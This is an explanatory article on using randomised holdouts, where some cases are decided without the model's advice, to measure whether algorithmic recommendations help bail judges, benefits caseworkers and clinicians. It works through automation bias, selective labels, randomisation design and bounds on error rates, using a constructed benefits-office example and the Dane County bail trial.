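# Randomised holdouts for detecting model failure and habitual deference in algorithm-assisted decisions

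## What a randomised holdout is and why ordinary records are not enough

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen share of live cases that people decide without seeing a model's recommendation, so that an organisation can compare those cases with the rest. The method suits settings where a statistical model advises and a person makes the final decision, such as a judge setting bail or a caseworker ruling on a benefit claim. The decision-maker sees the recommendation in most cases. For the held-out cases, the model still computes a recommendation and the system stores it.

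The comparison is useful because algorithmic advice does not reliably improve decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that each measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. The assisted people did best in only 16. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. A tool that helped at its launch may also stop helping later, because its recommendations go wrong more often or because staff no longer check them. Ordinary case records, even complete ones, are a poor guide to whether a tool helps or why it has stopped helping.

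### The four quantities

Four quantities describe each case. The usual notation comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), which analyses an experiment on bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. *A* is the model's recommendation, coded 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond (release without a deposit). *Z* is 1 if the judge received that recommendation and 0 if not. *D* is the judge's decision, coded the same way as *A*. *Y* is the outcome, for instance whether the arrested person failed to appear in court or committed a new crime.

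Cases with *Z* = 1 are shown cases, and those with *Z* = 0 are hidden cases. In a hidden case, the system logs its recommendation, *A*, without displaying it, which makes it a silent recommendation. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which *D* differs from *A*. An analyst can compute it separately for shown and hidden cases because the system logs *A* in both. An override is a disagreement with a recommendation that the decision-maker has seen, so hidden cases can contain disagreements but no overrides.

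Every case has two possible decisions: *D*(1), the one the judge would make with the recommendation in front of her, and *D*(0), the one she would make without it. Only one of them happens. Random assignment addresses this by making the cases where the recommendation is hidden resemble those where it is shown in everything except the display, including features nobody recorded, such as how an arrested person came across in the courtroom. Ordinary case files have no such contrast, because once an office switches a model on for everyone, *Z* equals 1 (recommendation shown) in every row.

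### A constructed example: the benefits office

An imaginary benefits office, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic short, decides whether to pay or refuse 10,000 claims a month. A model recommends one or the other and is right on 90% of claims, where "right" means the answer a full investigation would reach. Staff working without the model are right 80% of the time, both on claims the model gets right and on claims it gets wrong.

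In hidden cases, staff and the model agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), for a total of 74%. In shown cases, staff follow 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, so agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%. Staff are correct when they follow a right recommendation (81% of cases) or override a wrong one (0.1 × 0.4 = 4%), so their accuracy is 85%.

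| | Hidden cases | Shown cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the model is right | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement where the model is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Agreement overall | 74% | 87% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 85% |

The model helps, since the office would make 1,500 mistakes a month if staff saw its output on every claim and 2,000 if they never saw it. The assisted staff still do worse than the model would alone, as in the studies that McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

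The office's managers can see almost none of this table, because their records contain only one figure, 87% agreement. They don't know which recommendations were right, and if they show the model's recommendation on every claim, they have no data for the hidden column.

### What a high agreement rate leaves open

An agreement rate of 87%, or even 99%, does not show whether decisions are correct, though managers may find it reassuring. Suppose one office has a model that is right in 99% of cases and careful staff who catch every error. Agreement is 99% and every decision is correct. Suppose a second office has a model that is right in only 60% of cases and staff who accept 99% of its recommendations without reading the file. Agreement is again 99%, but about 40% of the decisions are wrong. No amount of extra data of the same kind would distinguish the two offices, because the rate measures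 how often staff and the model give the same answer, not how often that answer is correct.

A figure close to the 99% also comes from Poland. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes a scoring system that job centres used to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the computed profile, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, though they also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. A profile can be useless without being wrong, so these figures can't establish how many people were put in the wrong one, but they do show near-total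 agreement with a tool that many of its users didn't value.

The Wisconsin experiment, in which the judge saw only some of the recommendations, also shows that more agreement with recommendations does not necessarily mean better decisions. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of the 943 cases where it was hidden (69.9%) and 716 of the 948 where it was shown (75.5%). Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, but it did not change the judge's misclassification rate.

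The judge agreed with the instrument in 69.9% of cases where no advice was shown, so most of the agreement in the shown cases would have occurred anyway. Similarly, 74 of the 87 percentage points of agreement in the imaginary office need no influence from the model. A raw agreement rate therefore doesn't separate the model's influence from agreement that would have occurred without it.

Some of the persuasion may be habitual deference, which means following recommendations without regard to signs that they are wrong. Much of the literature calls this automation bias. The idea predates machine learning and comes from research on people who supervise machines, especially pilots and industrial plant operators. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant could expand the problems with its human operators rather than eliminate them. Designers leave the operator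 to watch for abnormal conditions, yet even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when very little happens. And if an organisation brings in a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it is hard to see how the people overseeing it can judge when to reject its answer. This difficulty applies with some force to a caseworker using a model.

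Later work on human operators distinguished complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system they trust, from a bias in which they give its output more weight than other evidence, including their own senses. Both seem to affect experts as well as novices. Both also depend on the system being fairly reliable, because people stay alert when they supervise a machine that often fails. Following a model that is right nine times in ten is often sensible, so we cannot tell from an agreement rate whether people are trusting the model for good reason or not paying attention.

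### Why recorded outcomes do not settle the matter

The office cannot check every decision against its outcome, because the decisions themselves determine which outcomes anyone gets to observe. If it could, it would not need to guess from agreement.

This is the problem of selective labels, a term Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Outcomes are visible only under some decisions, so the record cannot show what the other decision would have led to. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan and the model predicted default, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there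 was no repayment record to look up. He could therefore test the model where it was stricter than the staff, but not where it was more lenient.

The benefits office has the same gap. It can find overpayments by auditing the claims it pays, but a wrongly refused claim leaves no payment to audit, so the office learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals. Audits could therefore find no errors even if the model recommends too many refusals. More cases won't help, and neither will statistical adjustment for recorded characteristics if staff also act on information they don't record. Randomly withholding the model's recommendation doesn't reveal the missing outcomes either, but Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that it still identifies the difference in error rates between aided and unaided decisions.

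Even when outcomes are recorded, the model's predictions may have changed them by prompting people to act. This effect is called performative feedback. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give the example of QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, which lower the patient's risk. If the patient stays well, the score looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on such patients will underestimate the risk to people like them. Both errors grow with the effectiveness of the treatment.

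Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show how such a score can even look accurate. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% under full treatment. If the score is 30%, the doctor might give a moderate treatment that lowers the true risk to 30%. The score then matches the patient's risk exactly, but the data no longer show the 50% untreated risk that should have guided the doctor.

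A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers predictions that make themselves inaccurate as well as those that make themselves come true. The worry predates computers. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast. In the benefits office, a model's recommendation to refuse a claim might lead a caseworker to demand more documents. If the claimant then gives up, the file records a failed claim, which matches the model's recommendation.

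In a hidden case, nobody who could act on the recommendation sees it, so the outcome reflects the office's practice without the model. An organisation has to set up the holdout while it is deciding the cases, because an analyst cannot assemble one afterwards from old files. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against using people who received a score but went untreated. Those people are not a random sample, because the score may well be why they went untreated.

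### Test sets, trials and silent running

"Holdout" has an older meaning in machine learning, where it often refers to the test set, the past cases that developers set aside during training and then use to check the model's predictions. This check measures how well the model reproduces recorded answers, but no caseworker sees a recommendation and no decision changes.

A model can perform well on a test set and still cause harm in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital wants to reduce over-treatment among end-stage cancer patients, so it reserves palliative radiotherapy for those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly associates fast-growing tumours with short survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital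 now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it. They die sooner, which widens the gap in survival that the model predicts. The model distinguishes long from short survivors accurately both before and after deployment, even though its use leaves patients worse off. The same problem can arise in any office that validates a model only on old files, because the effect of using a model depends on what people do with it.

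A randomised trial before launch does measure that effect. It works in nearly the same way as a holdout, with one group that gets the advice and one that doesn't, but it differs in timing and purpose. An organisation runs a trial for a fixed period to decide whether to adopt a tool, often with staff who have never used it. It keeps a holdout going after adoption, while the population shifts, developers update the model and staff settle into habits. Chislett and colleagues, like Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, want holdouts chiefly as a source of uncontaminated data for retraining. They note that a randomly sampled holdout would also serve to evaluate the model's effect.

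Finally, silent running means computing a recommendation for every case and displaying none. It is cheap and safe, and many of the figures it yields are useful. The benefits office would learn that its unaided staff agree with the model 74% of the time, but not that they follow 60% of wrong recommendations when they can see them, because nobody has seen any. D'Amour points out that an analyst can rerun a model on any old case, but nobody can rerun a human decision. Once a caseworker has seen the recommendation for a claim, the office can't find out what she would have decided without it. Running silently in spring and showing everything from summer wouldn't reveal this either, because a new benefit rule or a change in who applies could account for any difference between the seasons. The office needs both shown and hidden cases in the same month, assigned at random.

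## How cases are withheld: units, logging and blinding

Setting up a holdout is mostly software work, and the order of the steps matters. In the benefits office, each claim would go through six steps.

1. A claim arrives, and the system checks that the file contains everything the model needs.
2. The model scores the claim.
3. A random rule assigns the claim to shown or hidden.
4. The system logs the recommendation, the assignment, the time, the model's version and the inputs it used, for shown and hidden claims alike.
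5. The caseworker decides, with or without a recommendation on her screen.
6. The office later collects the outcome, using the same audit for both groups.

Some holdout proposals do not include a silent recommendation. In an example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, nobody calculates a score for the held-out patients, and retraining the model does not require one. An office could run the model on held-out files later, but the result might differ from what the live system would have produced at the time, because staff correct files and developers change software.

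Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe PRECISE, a trial at six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Atlanta. It tests an alert about which intravenous fluid to give patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When a doctor orders normal saline, the software checks that the patient is an adult with a suspected infection and a full set of vital signs. It then assigns the patient to one of four groups by comparing five measurements with each group's typical values. Earlier analyses suggested that one group, Group D, does better on a different type of fluid. For Group D patients, the software randomly draws a 1 or a 2, and shows the doctor an alert suggesting the switch only if it draws a 2. The log records the patient's identifier, the draw and its time. The system screened 361,522 emergency visits and randomised 2,012 patients,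 1,030 of them to the alert.

The log needs to record both whether a patient was assigned to the alert and whether the alert was displayed, because the two can differ. A PRECISE patient assigned to the alert might never trigger one, for instance because the doctor called out the order in an emergency instead of typing it. Morrison and colleagues still keep every randomised patient in the study. Patients whose orders are called out are probably among the sickest, and dropping them from the alert group alone would make that group look healthier than the other.

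### Cases, caseworkers, offices or days

The random rule doesn't have to work on single cases. It can also assign a whole caseworker, office or day to shown or hidden.

| Unit | Protects against | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Differences between staff, offices and dates | One person decides both with and without advice, so lessons carry over |
| Decision-maker | Carry-over within one person's work | Far fewer units; colleagues still talk |
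| Site | Talk between colleagues; competition for shared resources | Fewer units still; sites serve different populations |
| Time period | Mixing of shown and hidden cases on the same day | Periods differ; habits carry over; staff can delay cases |

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, sorted 274 trials of algorithmic assistance by unit of randomisation. An AI tool classified the trials first, and Wang then made 64 corrections to its classifications. After these corrections, 189 trials randomised decision-makers, 52 randomised decisions and 11 randomised clusters of decision-makers. Three quarters of the 274 took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. Researchers in those settings can recruit more participants, whereas an office has to work with the staff it has.

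Randomising by case suits many offices. The Wisconsin bail experiment, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, had a single judge, so randomising by judge was impossible. Where there are several caseworkers, each decides claims from both groups, so a careless caseworker affects both about equally.

The office still has to decide what counts as a case. Furmaga, Reeder and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*, used a year of records from a Texas hospital system, in which 6,214 patients with diabetes made 11,859 outpatient visits. If the software randomises at every visit, the algorithm's output for the same patient can be hidden in March and shown in June, and her health in July may reflect both. Randomising each patient only once avoids this but gives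 fewer units. In the benefits office, a claimant who reapplies should probably keep her first assignment.

Randomising by caseworker stops advice on one claim from affecting how the same person decides the next claim without advice. But an office with 40 caseworkers then has only 40 units, however many claims they decide, which greatly affects how large the holdout must be. Claims also have to be assigned without regard to which group the caseworker is in. If a supervisor sends awkward claims to caseworkers who have the model, the two groups of claims are no longer comparable.

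How much carry-over to expect depends on how many cases each person handles. Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, report a trial at UCLA Health of an alert that discourages doctors from repeating a blood-sugar test within 30 days. They considered randomising doctors but chose patients because they expected little carry-over and wanted the larger number of units. Of the 249 clinicians involved, 201 had only one encounter with an enrolled patient, and 25 dealt with patients from both groups. A benefits caseworker decides claims all day and would soon handle some from both groups, so a benefits office can't assume carry-over will be low.

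Randomising whole sites deals with influence between colleagues, but few organisations have enough sites for chance to even out the differences between them. In one variant, the stepped wedge, sites start using the tool on staggered dates assigned at random, until every site has it. Only two of the 11 cluster trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review used this design.

Randomising by period, such as a day, is simpler to run because either everyone sees recommendations that day or nobody does. Monday's claims may differ from Friday's, but randomising over many days deals with this. Caseworkers can also keep a difficult claim for the next day if they know recommendations will be shown then. Telling staff each day's assignment only when they start work prevents this planning, but they can still hold a claim over in the hope that recommendations will be shown the next day.

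Simply comparing the months before and after a launch is weaker still. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Of these, 56 compared periods without randomising, and only 12 of those allowed for seasonal changes. Fifty of the 56 reported better prescribing, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials. The alerts and hospitals differed too, so study design may not explain the whole gap, but it would be unwise to take the higher figure at face value.

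### An assignment nobody can predict or change

Many record systems have lacked a tool for randomising, so hospitals have often used a number the system already stores. For example, the system might show alerts only for patients with odd patient numbers. To test whether this is random enough, Furmaga and colleagues ran the resulting sequences through the US standards agency's test suite for random number generators. The sequences passed 10 or 11 of the 11 tests for which there was enough data. Patients with odd and even numbers also looked similar in age, illnesses and other characteristics.

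Those results support the rule as a way of splitting patients fairly, but they don't address its main weakness. The tests examine only the sequence of odds and evens, but a caseworker can see the claim number. Once she works out the rule, she knows which claims will come without advice. Sarkisian and colleagues object to identifier rules partly for this reason. If she likes having the advice, she might reopen hard hidden claims under new numbers until she gets it. The hidden group would then have a larger share of easy claims, making unaided staff look better than they are and the model look less useful.

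An office can still use a stored identifier to assign claims if it combines the identifier with a secret key and scrambles the result. The same claim then always gets the same assignment, but nobody without the key can work it out. Alternatively, the office can draw the assignment at the last moment. In *Personalised approach to venous thromboembolism prophylaxis in heavier critically ill patients (PROSPER)*, a trial of blood-thinner prescribing, the software drew a group when the doctor began the prescription but hid it until she had checked the exclusion criteria and was ready to authorise the drug.

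Balancing the groups can make assignments predictable again. The UCLA software assigned patients in blocks with equal numbers of shown and hidden cases, separately for each combination of age band and previous test result. In a block of four, anyone who has seen two shown cases and one hidden case knows the next will be hidden. The software therefore varied the block length at random between four, six and eight.

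Staff also shouldn't be able to change an assignment once it is made. *Rapid centralised randomisation in emergency setting trials using a smartphone* describes a tool that locks each patient's group in the study database. If the benefits office lets a caseworker reveal a recommendation in an emergency, the system should log the reveal and still count the claim in the hidden group.

Trialists call this protection allocation concealment, meaning that nobody who enters a case can know its group beforehand. Bell and colleagues reviewed 13 randomised trials of computerised alerts and found that only two concealed the allocation. Four did not, and the reviewers could not tell for the other seven. They find this unsurprising, since clinicians are likely to notice a new alert system. That seems a better excuse for failing to blind doctors than for failing to conceal the allocation, because a doctor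 can know about the alerts without knowing whether her next patient will trigger one.

### Who can stay unaware

Concealment ends when the caseworker opens the claim and sees whether it has a recommendation. Bell and colleagues count three of the 13 trials as having blinded the clinicians. A hospital probably cannot hide from a doctor that an alert has appeared, but it can avoid telling her that the alert is part of an experiment. UCLA Health told neither doctors nor patients about the study and skipped its usual staff email about new alerts. The PRECISE alert, by contrast, opened with the name of the trial.

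This kind of secrecy won't last in a permanent holdout, since staff will notice that some claims arrive without advice. They may then take a blank panel as a sign that someone is checking their work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge whose response to an algorithm depends partly on how the study was designed. If extra care on hidden claims raised unaided accuracy in the benefits office from 80% to 82%, the measured benefit of the office's model would fall from five percentage points to three, although its real benefit had not changed. The office might reduce this effect by explaining the holdout to staff as a check on the model and never using hidden claims to appraise individuals.

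The person the decision concerns can and should remain unaware of which group their case is in. A claimant who hears that the algorithm recommended refusal might give up, or appeal sooner, whatever the caseworker decided. Outcomes would then differ between the groups for a reason other than the decisions. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that showing the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the decision. Letters to claimants therefore shouldn't mention whether the caseworker saw a recommendation.

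Asking for consent can also break the blinding. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning about drugs that may harm patients with acute kidney injury. The ethics board waived consent, partly because asking for it would have alerted people to the injury. The patients did not know they were in a trial, and the investigators did not know which group each patient was in. The benefits office could blind its auditors in the same way by removing the assignment from each file before an auditor opens it.

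### How the two groups contaminate each other

Advice can still influence hidden cases when the random assignment is sound, most likely through learning. A caseworker who has seen the model recommend refusal for a certain pattern of earnings a hundred times may start refusing such claims unprompted. Suppose staff come to treat a fifth of hidden claims as they would if they could see the recommendation. Accuracy on hidden claims rises from 80% to 81%, and agreement with the model rises from 74% to 76.6%. The measured benefit of showing the advice then falls from five points to four, even though the office is making better decisions overall.

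Wilson and colleagues chose a sample large enough to tolerate 10% contamination. They cite simulations in which enlarging the sample dealt with contamination more efficiently than randomising whole groups. They also checked whether the alert's effect faded the longer it had run in a hospital, and whether it was weaker among clinicians who had already seen many alerts, since either could be a sign of contamination. They found neither pattern (*p* = 0.51 and 0.48). Wang and Baiocchi report that a similar test on the Wisconsin data also found nothing, but may have been too weak to detect an effect.

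A fading effect would still have been ambiguous, since doctors might be applying what they learned from the alerts to hidden patients, or might have tired of the alerts. The log helps to distinguish these explanations because learning raises agreement with the algorithm in hidden cases, while fatigue lowers it in shown cases, provided the mix of cases stays the same. Repeated use has other effects on a holdout randomised by case, and these need a separate design.

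The software can also reveal the score indirectly. A system that stores a silent recommendation might feed the same field to a supervisor's dashboard, or to a work queue that puts the riskiest claims first. The caseworker then learns roughly what the model recommended without opening the panel. Before launch, the office should trace every screen and report that draws on the score, restrict access to the field, and log who looks at it.

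Wang and Baiocchi note that clinicians may influence each other's view of an algorithm, for better or worse. A caseworker without advice may also ask a colleague what the model usually recommends for similar claims. If caseworkers are the unit of randomisation, these conversations weaken the contrast between those with and without advice, which the design was meant to protect.

Competition for a limited resource, by contrast, can make a tool look better than it is. If a hospital had ten free intensive-care beds and two groups of similar patients, doctors without alerts would give five beds to each group. If alerts led them to admit eight shown patients, only two beds would remain for the hidden ones. The comparison would show a gap of six admissions, yet the hospital would admit ten patients either way. The benefits office would have the same problem if investigating shown claims left its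 investigators less time for hidden ones. Sarkisian and colleagues expected contamination to push their result towards no effect, which is reasonable for learning but would be wrong for competition. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases, so that shown and hidden patients don't compete for the same beds.

### Silent testing before launch

Before showing anyone a system's recommendations, an organisation can find many faults by running it silently and recalculating some of its answers elsewhere. During a run like this, the PRECISE team recalculated the answers for 25 randomly selected cases, with at least five from each of the four patient groups. The two calculations agreed in 21 cases. In the other four, the record system had replaced missing vital signs with zeros before classifying the patients.

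This error would have been hard to catch any other way. Group D patients typically have low blood pressure, so a missing reading entered as zero could have looked like an extreme case and triggered an alert. A doctor would have seen an ordinary alert, or nothing if the patient was in the hidden group. Tests on a developer's own data would probably have missed the error too, because the zeros came from the hospital's record system and not from the algorithm. Morrison and colleagues added rules that stop the calculation when a vital sign is missing, then checked another 25 cases, all of which matched.

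A clean sample of 25 is only modest reassurance, because it would miss a fault that affects one case in fifty about 60% of the time. Since logging continues in a holdout after launch, the benefits office could recalculate a fresh sample every month, drawn from both shown and hidden claims.

The display needs a separate test. The PRECISE team created 15 simulated patients: five in Group D assigned to the alert, five in Group D assigned to usual care, and five from other groups. As intended, the alert appeared for only two of them. It stayed off for the ten who should never receive it, and for three in the alert group who had passed through a general ward or stayed too long in hospital. The data checks still had a gap, because the software treats a non-numeric entry as missing but accepts any number. A heart rate mistyped as 800 would still go into the calculation.

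## What comparing shown and hidden cases can prove

The holdout randomly divides the benefits office's claims into two groups, one with the model's recommendation shown and one with it hidden. In both groups, the office lacks outcomes for the claims it refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the office can still work out how much showing the recommendation changes the error rate. It can't work out the error rate in either group, and it can only put bounds on how well the model would do if it decided alone.

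### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In this framework, each case has two possible outcomes, just as it has two possible decisions, *D*(1) and *D*(0). *Y*(0) is the outcome that would follow decision 0, and *Y*(1) is the outcome that would follow decision 1. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because both are possible in every case but only one happens. For *D*, the number in brackets records whether the decision-maker saw the recommendation, while for *Y* it records which decision she made.

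In the benefits office, let decision 0 be paying the claim and decision 1 be refusing it. *Y*(0) is then what an audit would find if the office paid, with 1 meaning the claimant was not entitled to the money and 0 meaning she was. In Wisconsin, *Y*(0) is what an arrested person would do after release on a signature bond, with 1 meaning a new crime or a missed court date.

The framework judges every decision against *Y*(0). Paying someone who isn't entitled is a false negative, and refusing someone who is entitled is a false positive. For a judge, the false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends, and the false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The overall error measure adds the two:

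*R* = (false negatives as a share of all cases) + *ℓ* × (false positives as a share of all cases)

The weight *ℓ* is the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. When *ℓ* is 1, *R* is the ordinary misclassification rate.

The proof needs three assumptions.

- **Single-blinding.** Showing the recommendation can affect the outcome only by changing the decision.
- **Unconfounded assignment.** Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether the recommendation appears is unrelated to the recommendation itself, to the potential decisions and to the potential outcomes.
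- **Overlap.** Every kind of case has some chance of being shown and some chance of being hidden.

Random assignment guarantees the last two. The odds don't have to be equal. The office could hide the recommendation for 10% of simple claims and 5% of complex ones, as long as it compares shown and hidden cases within each type before averaging. But if it always displays the recommendation for suspected fraud, the holdout provides no information about those cases. Single-blinding depends on procedure, such as what the office mentions in letters to claimants. The notation also assumes there is no contamination, meaning that the assignment of one case doesn't affect the decision in another.

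The proof requires no assumption about how the caseworker decides. It holds even if she relies on a hunch or on a phone call she never wrote down.

### Why the difference is known when the error rates are not

Suppose the office takes 1,000 hidden claims and 1,000 shown claims and audits every claim it pays. Ignoring chance variation, the staff in the constructed example might produce these counts.

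| | Hidden claims | Shown claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, and the claimant was entitled | 560 | 595 |
| Paid, and the claimant was not entitled | 60 | 45 |
| Refused, entitlement unknown | 380 | 360 |

The false negatives can be counted directly. Staff wrongly paid 60 of every 1,000 claims when the recommendation was hidden and 45 of every 1,000 when it was shown, so showing it prevented 15 wrong payments per 1,000 claims.

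The false positives are somewhere among the refusals, and nobody can count them. Call the number of entitled claimants in each group *V*. The office doesn't know *V*, but it assigned the claims at random, so *V* is the same in both groups apart from chance. Staff either paid or refused each entitled claimant. They paid 560 of them in the hidden group, so they must have wrongly refused *V* − 560. In the shown group they wrongly refused *V* − 595. Subtracting one from the other removes *V*:

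(*V* − 595) − (*V* − 560) = −35

The recommendation therefore prevented 35 wrong refusals and 15 wrong payments. That is 50 fewer errors per 1,000 claims, which matches the rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% in the constructed example. The office calculated this reduction without learning the outcome of any refused claim.

In the notation of the framework, random assignment makes Pr(*Y*(0) = 0) equal in the two groups, and in each group that probability is the sum of the entitled claimants whom staff paid and those whom they refused. Rearranging gives:

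Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(1) = 1) − Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(0) = 1) = Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(0) = 0) − Pr(*Y*(0) = 0, *D*(1) = 0)

The left side is the change in false positives. The right side contains only paid claims, which the office can audit. The 2025 article prints this step with the sign reversed. The sign is correct in the theorem immediately after it and throughout the 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

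The error rates do depend on *V*. The counts above are compatible with any *V* from 595 to 940, and the errors per 1,000 claims vary greatly over that range.

| Entitled claimants per 1,000 (*V*) | Errors, hidden | Errors, shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 700 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 900 | 400 | 350 | 50 |

This limits what managers can announce. They can report that the recommendation puts five more claims in every hundred right. They can't report that it cut errors by a quarter, because the same data would fit a cut of a half or an eighth. (In the constructed example *V* is 700, so a quarter happens to be correct.)

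The analyst can get the same result without laying out the counts. She scores each claim 1 if staff paid it wrongly, −*ℓ* if they paid it correctly and 0 if they refused it, then compares the average scores of the two groups. With equal weights, the hidden claims average (60 − 560)/1,000 = −0.50 and the shown claims average −0.55. The difference is −0.05, the same five points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also give a version that adjusts for recorded characteristics. It can handle records from an office that never randomised, but that office would have to argue that the display was as good as random among similar cases, whereas an office with a holdout can show that its software randomised the display.

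### Why the model alone can only be bounded

In the constructed example, the model alone would do better than the assisted staff. The office can't observe this directly in its holdout because it has no group of claims that the model decided by itself, but it does have the model's recommendation on every claim.

When staff and the model agree on a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements determine which is right more often. They disagree on 260 of the 1,000 hidden claims, and these disagreements are of two kinds.

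In 110 cases, staff paid a claim that the model would have refused. The office can audit these cases, and it finds that 56 of the claimants were entitled and 54 were not. The model would have made 56 mistakes and staff made 54, so they did about equally well on these cases.

In the other 150 cases, staff refused a claim that the model would have paid, and the outcomes are missing. The model could have been right in all of these cases, none of them, or any number in between, depending on how many of the claimants were entitled. On the hidden claims alone, the model might therefore make anywhere from 148 fewer mistakes than unaided staff to 152 more.

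The shown group narrows this range. Both groups contain 660 claims that the model recommends paying, with the same mix of entitled and unentitled claimants. Staff who saw the recommendation paid more of these claims, so the audits revealed more outcomes. They found 567 entitled claimants and 18 unentitled ones, compared with 504 and 6 in the hidden group. So of the hidden group's 150 refusals with unknown outcomes, at least 63 must involve entitled claimants and at least 12 must involve unentitled ones. The model therefore makes between 124 fewer mistakes and 26 more than unaided staff. The true figure in the example is 100 fewer, but the office can't rule out that its unaided staff are slightly better than the model.

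The model could be anywhere from 7.4 percentage points better than assisted staff to 7.6 points worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that ranges calculated in this way are as narrow as the data allow without extra assumptions. These figures don't support a manager who wants to replace the caseworkers with the model, even though replacing them would be the right decision in this invented office.

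The width of the range has a formula:

(1 + *ℓ*) × (share of claims the model would pay − largest share proved entitled − largest share proved not entitled)

Both proved shares count only claims that the model would pay, and each is the larger of the two groups' figures. Here the range is 2 × (66% − 56.7% − 1.8%) = 15 percentage points wide. It widens when staff refuse more of the claims that the model would pay, and when the office gives more weight to wrong refusals. Claims that staff paid but the model would refuse don't widen it, because the office knows what happened after it paid them.

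A bigger holdout doesn't help much either. Ten times as many claims would have ten times as many missing outcomes, so the range would stay at 15 points, and only the extra margin for chance would shrink. Recorded characteristics are more useful because an analyst can use them to calculate the range separately for different kinds of claim and average the results. This may narrow the range, though each added characteristic makes estimation harder.

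The same calculation works for any rule that an analyst can run on old files. The office could use this month's holdout to bound the performance of a model that a vendor is offering for next year, without showing anyone the model's output.

### The Dane County trial

The experiment behind this framework tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment for people awaiting trial in the United States. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development. The assessment uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

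*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county assigned hearings. People still in custody after an arrest go before a court official called a commissioner, usually within a couple of days. The county used something like a coin flip to decide whether the commissioner received a paper printout of the assessment. It introduced the tool in late spring 2017, began randomising about a month later and stopped randomising at the end of 2019.

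Over the same years, it also shortened the wait for a first hearing, sent more text-message reminders of court dates and tested fewer people for drugs. In the trial, these changes applied equally to both groups.

The interim report covers 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months, with one year of follow-up. Greiner and colleagues estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the information they would eventually have. They found a mild shift towards the recommendations. A stronger effect, which they said less about, was that bail decisions varied less when the commissioner had the printout.

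Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version of these data. They kept only first arrests, so that an earlier hearing was less likely to affect a later one for the same person. This left 943 hidden cases and 948 shown ones.

| | Hidden (943) | Shown (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
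| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

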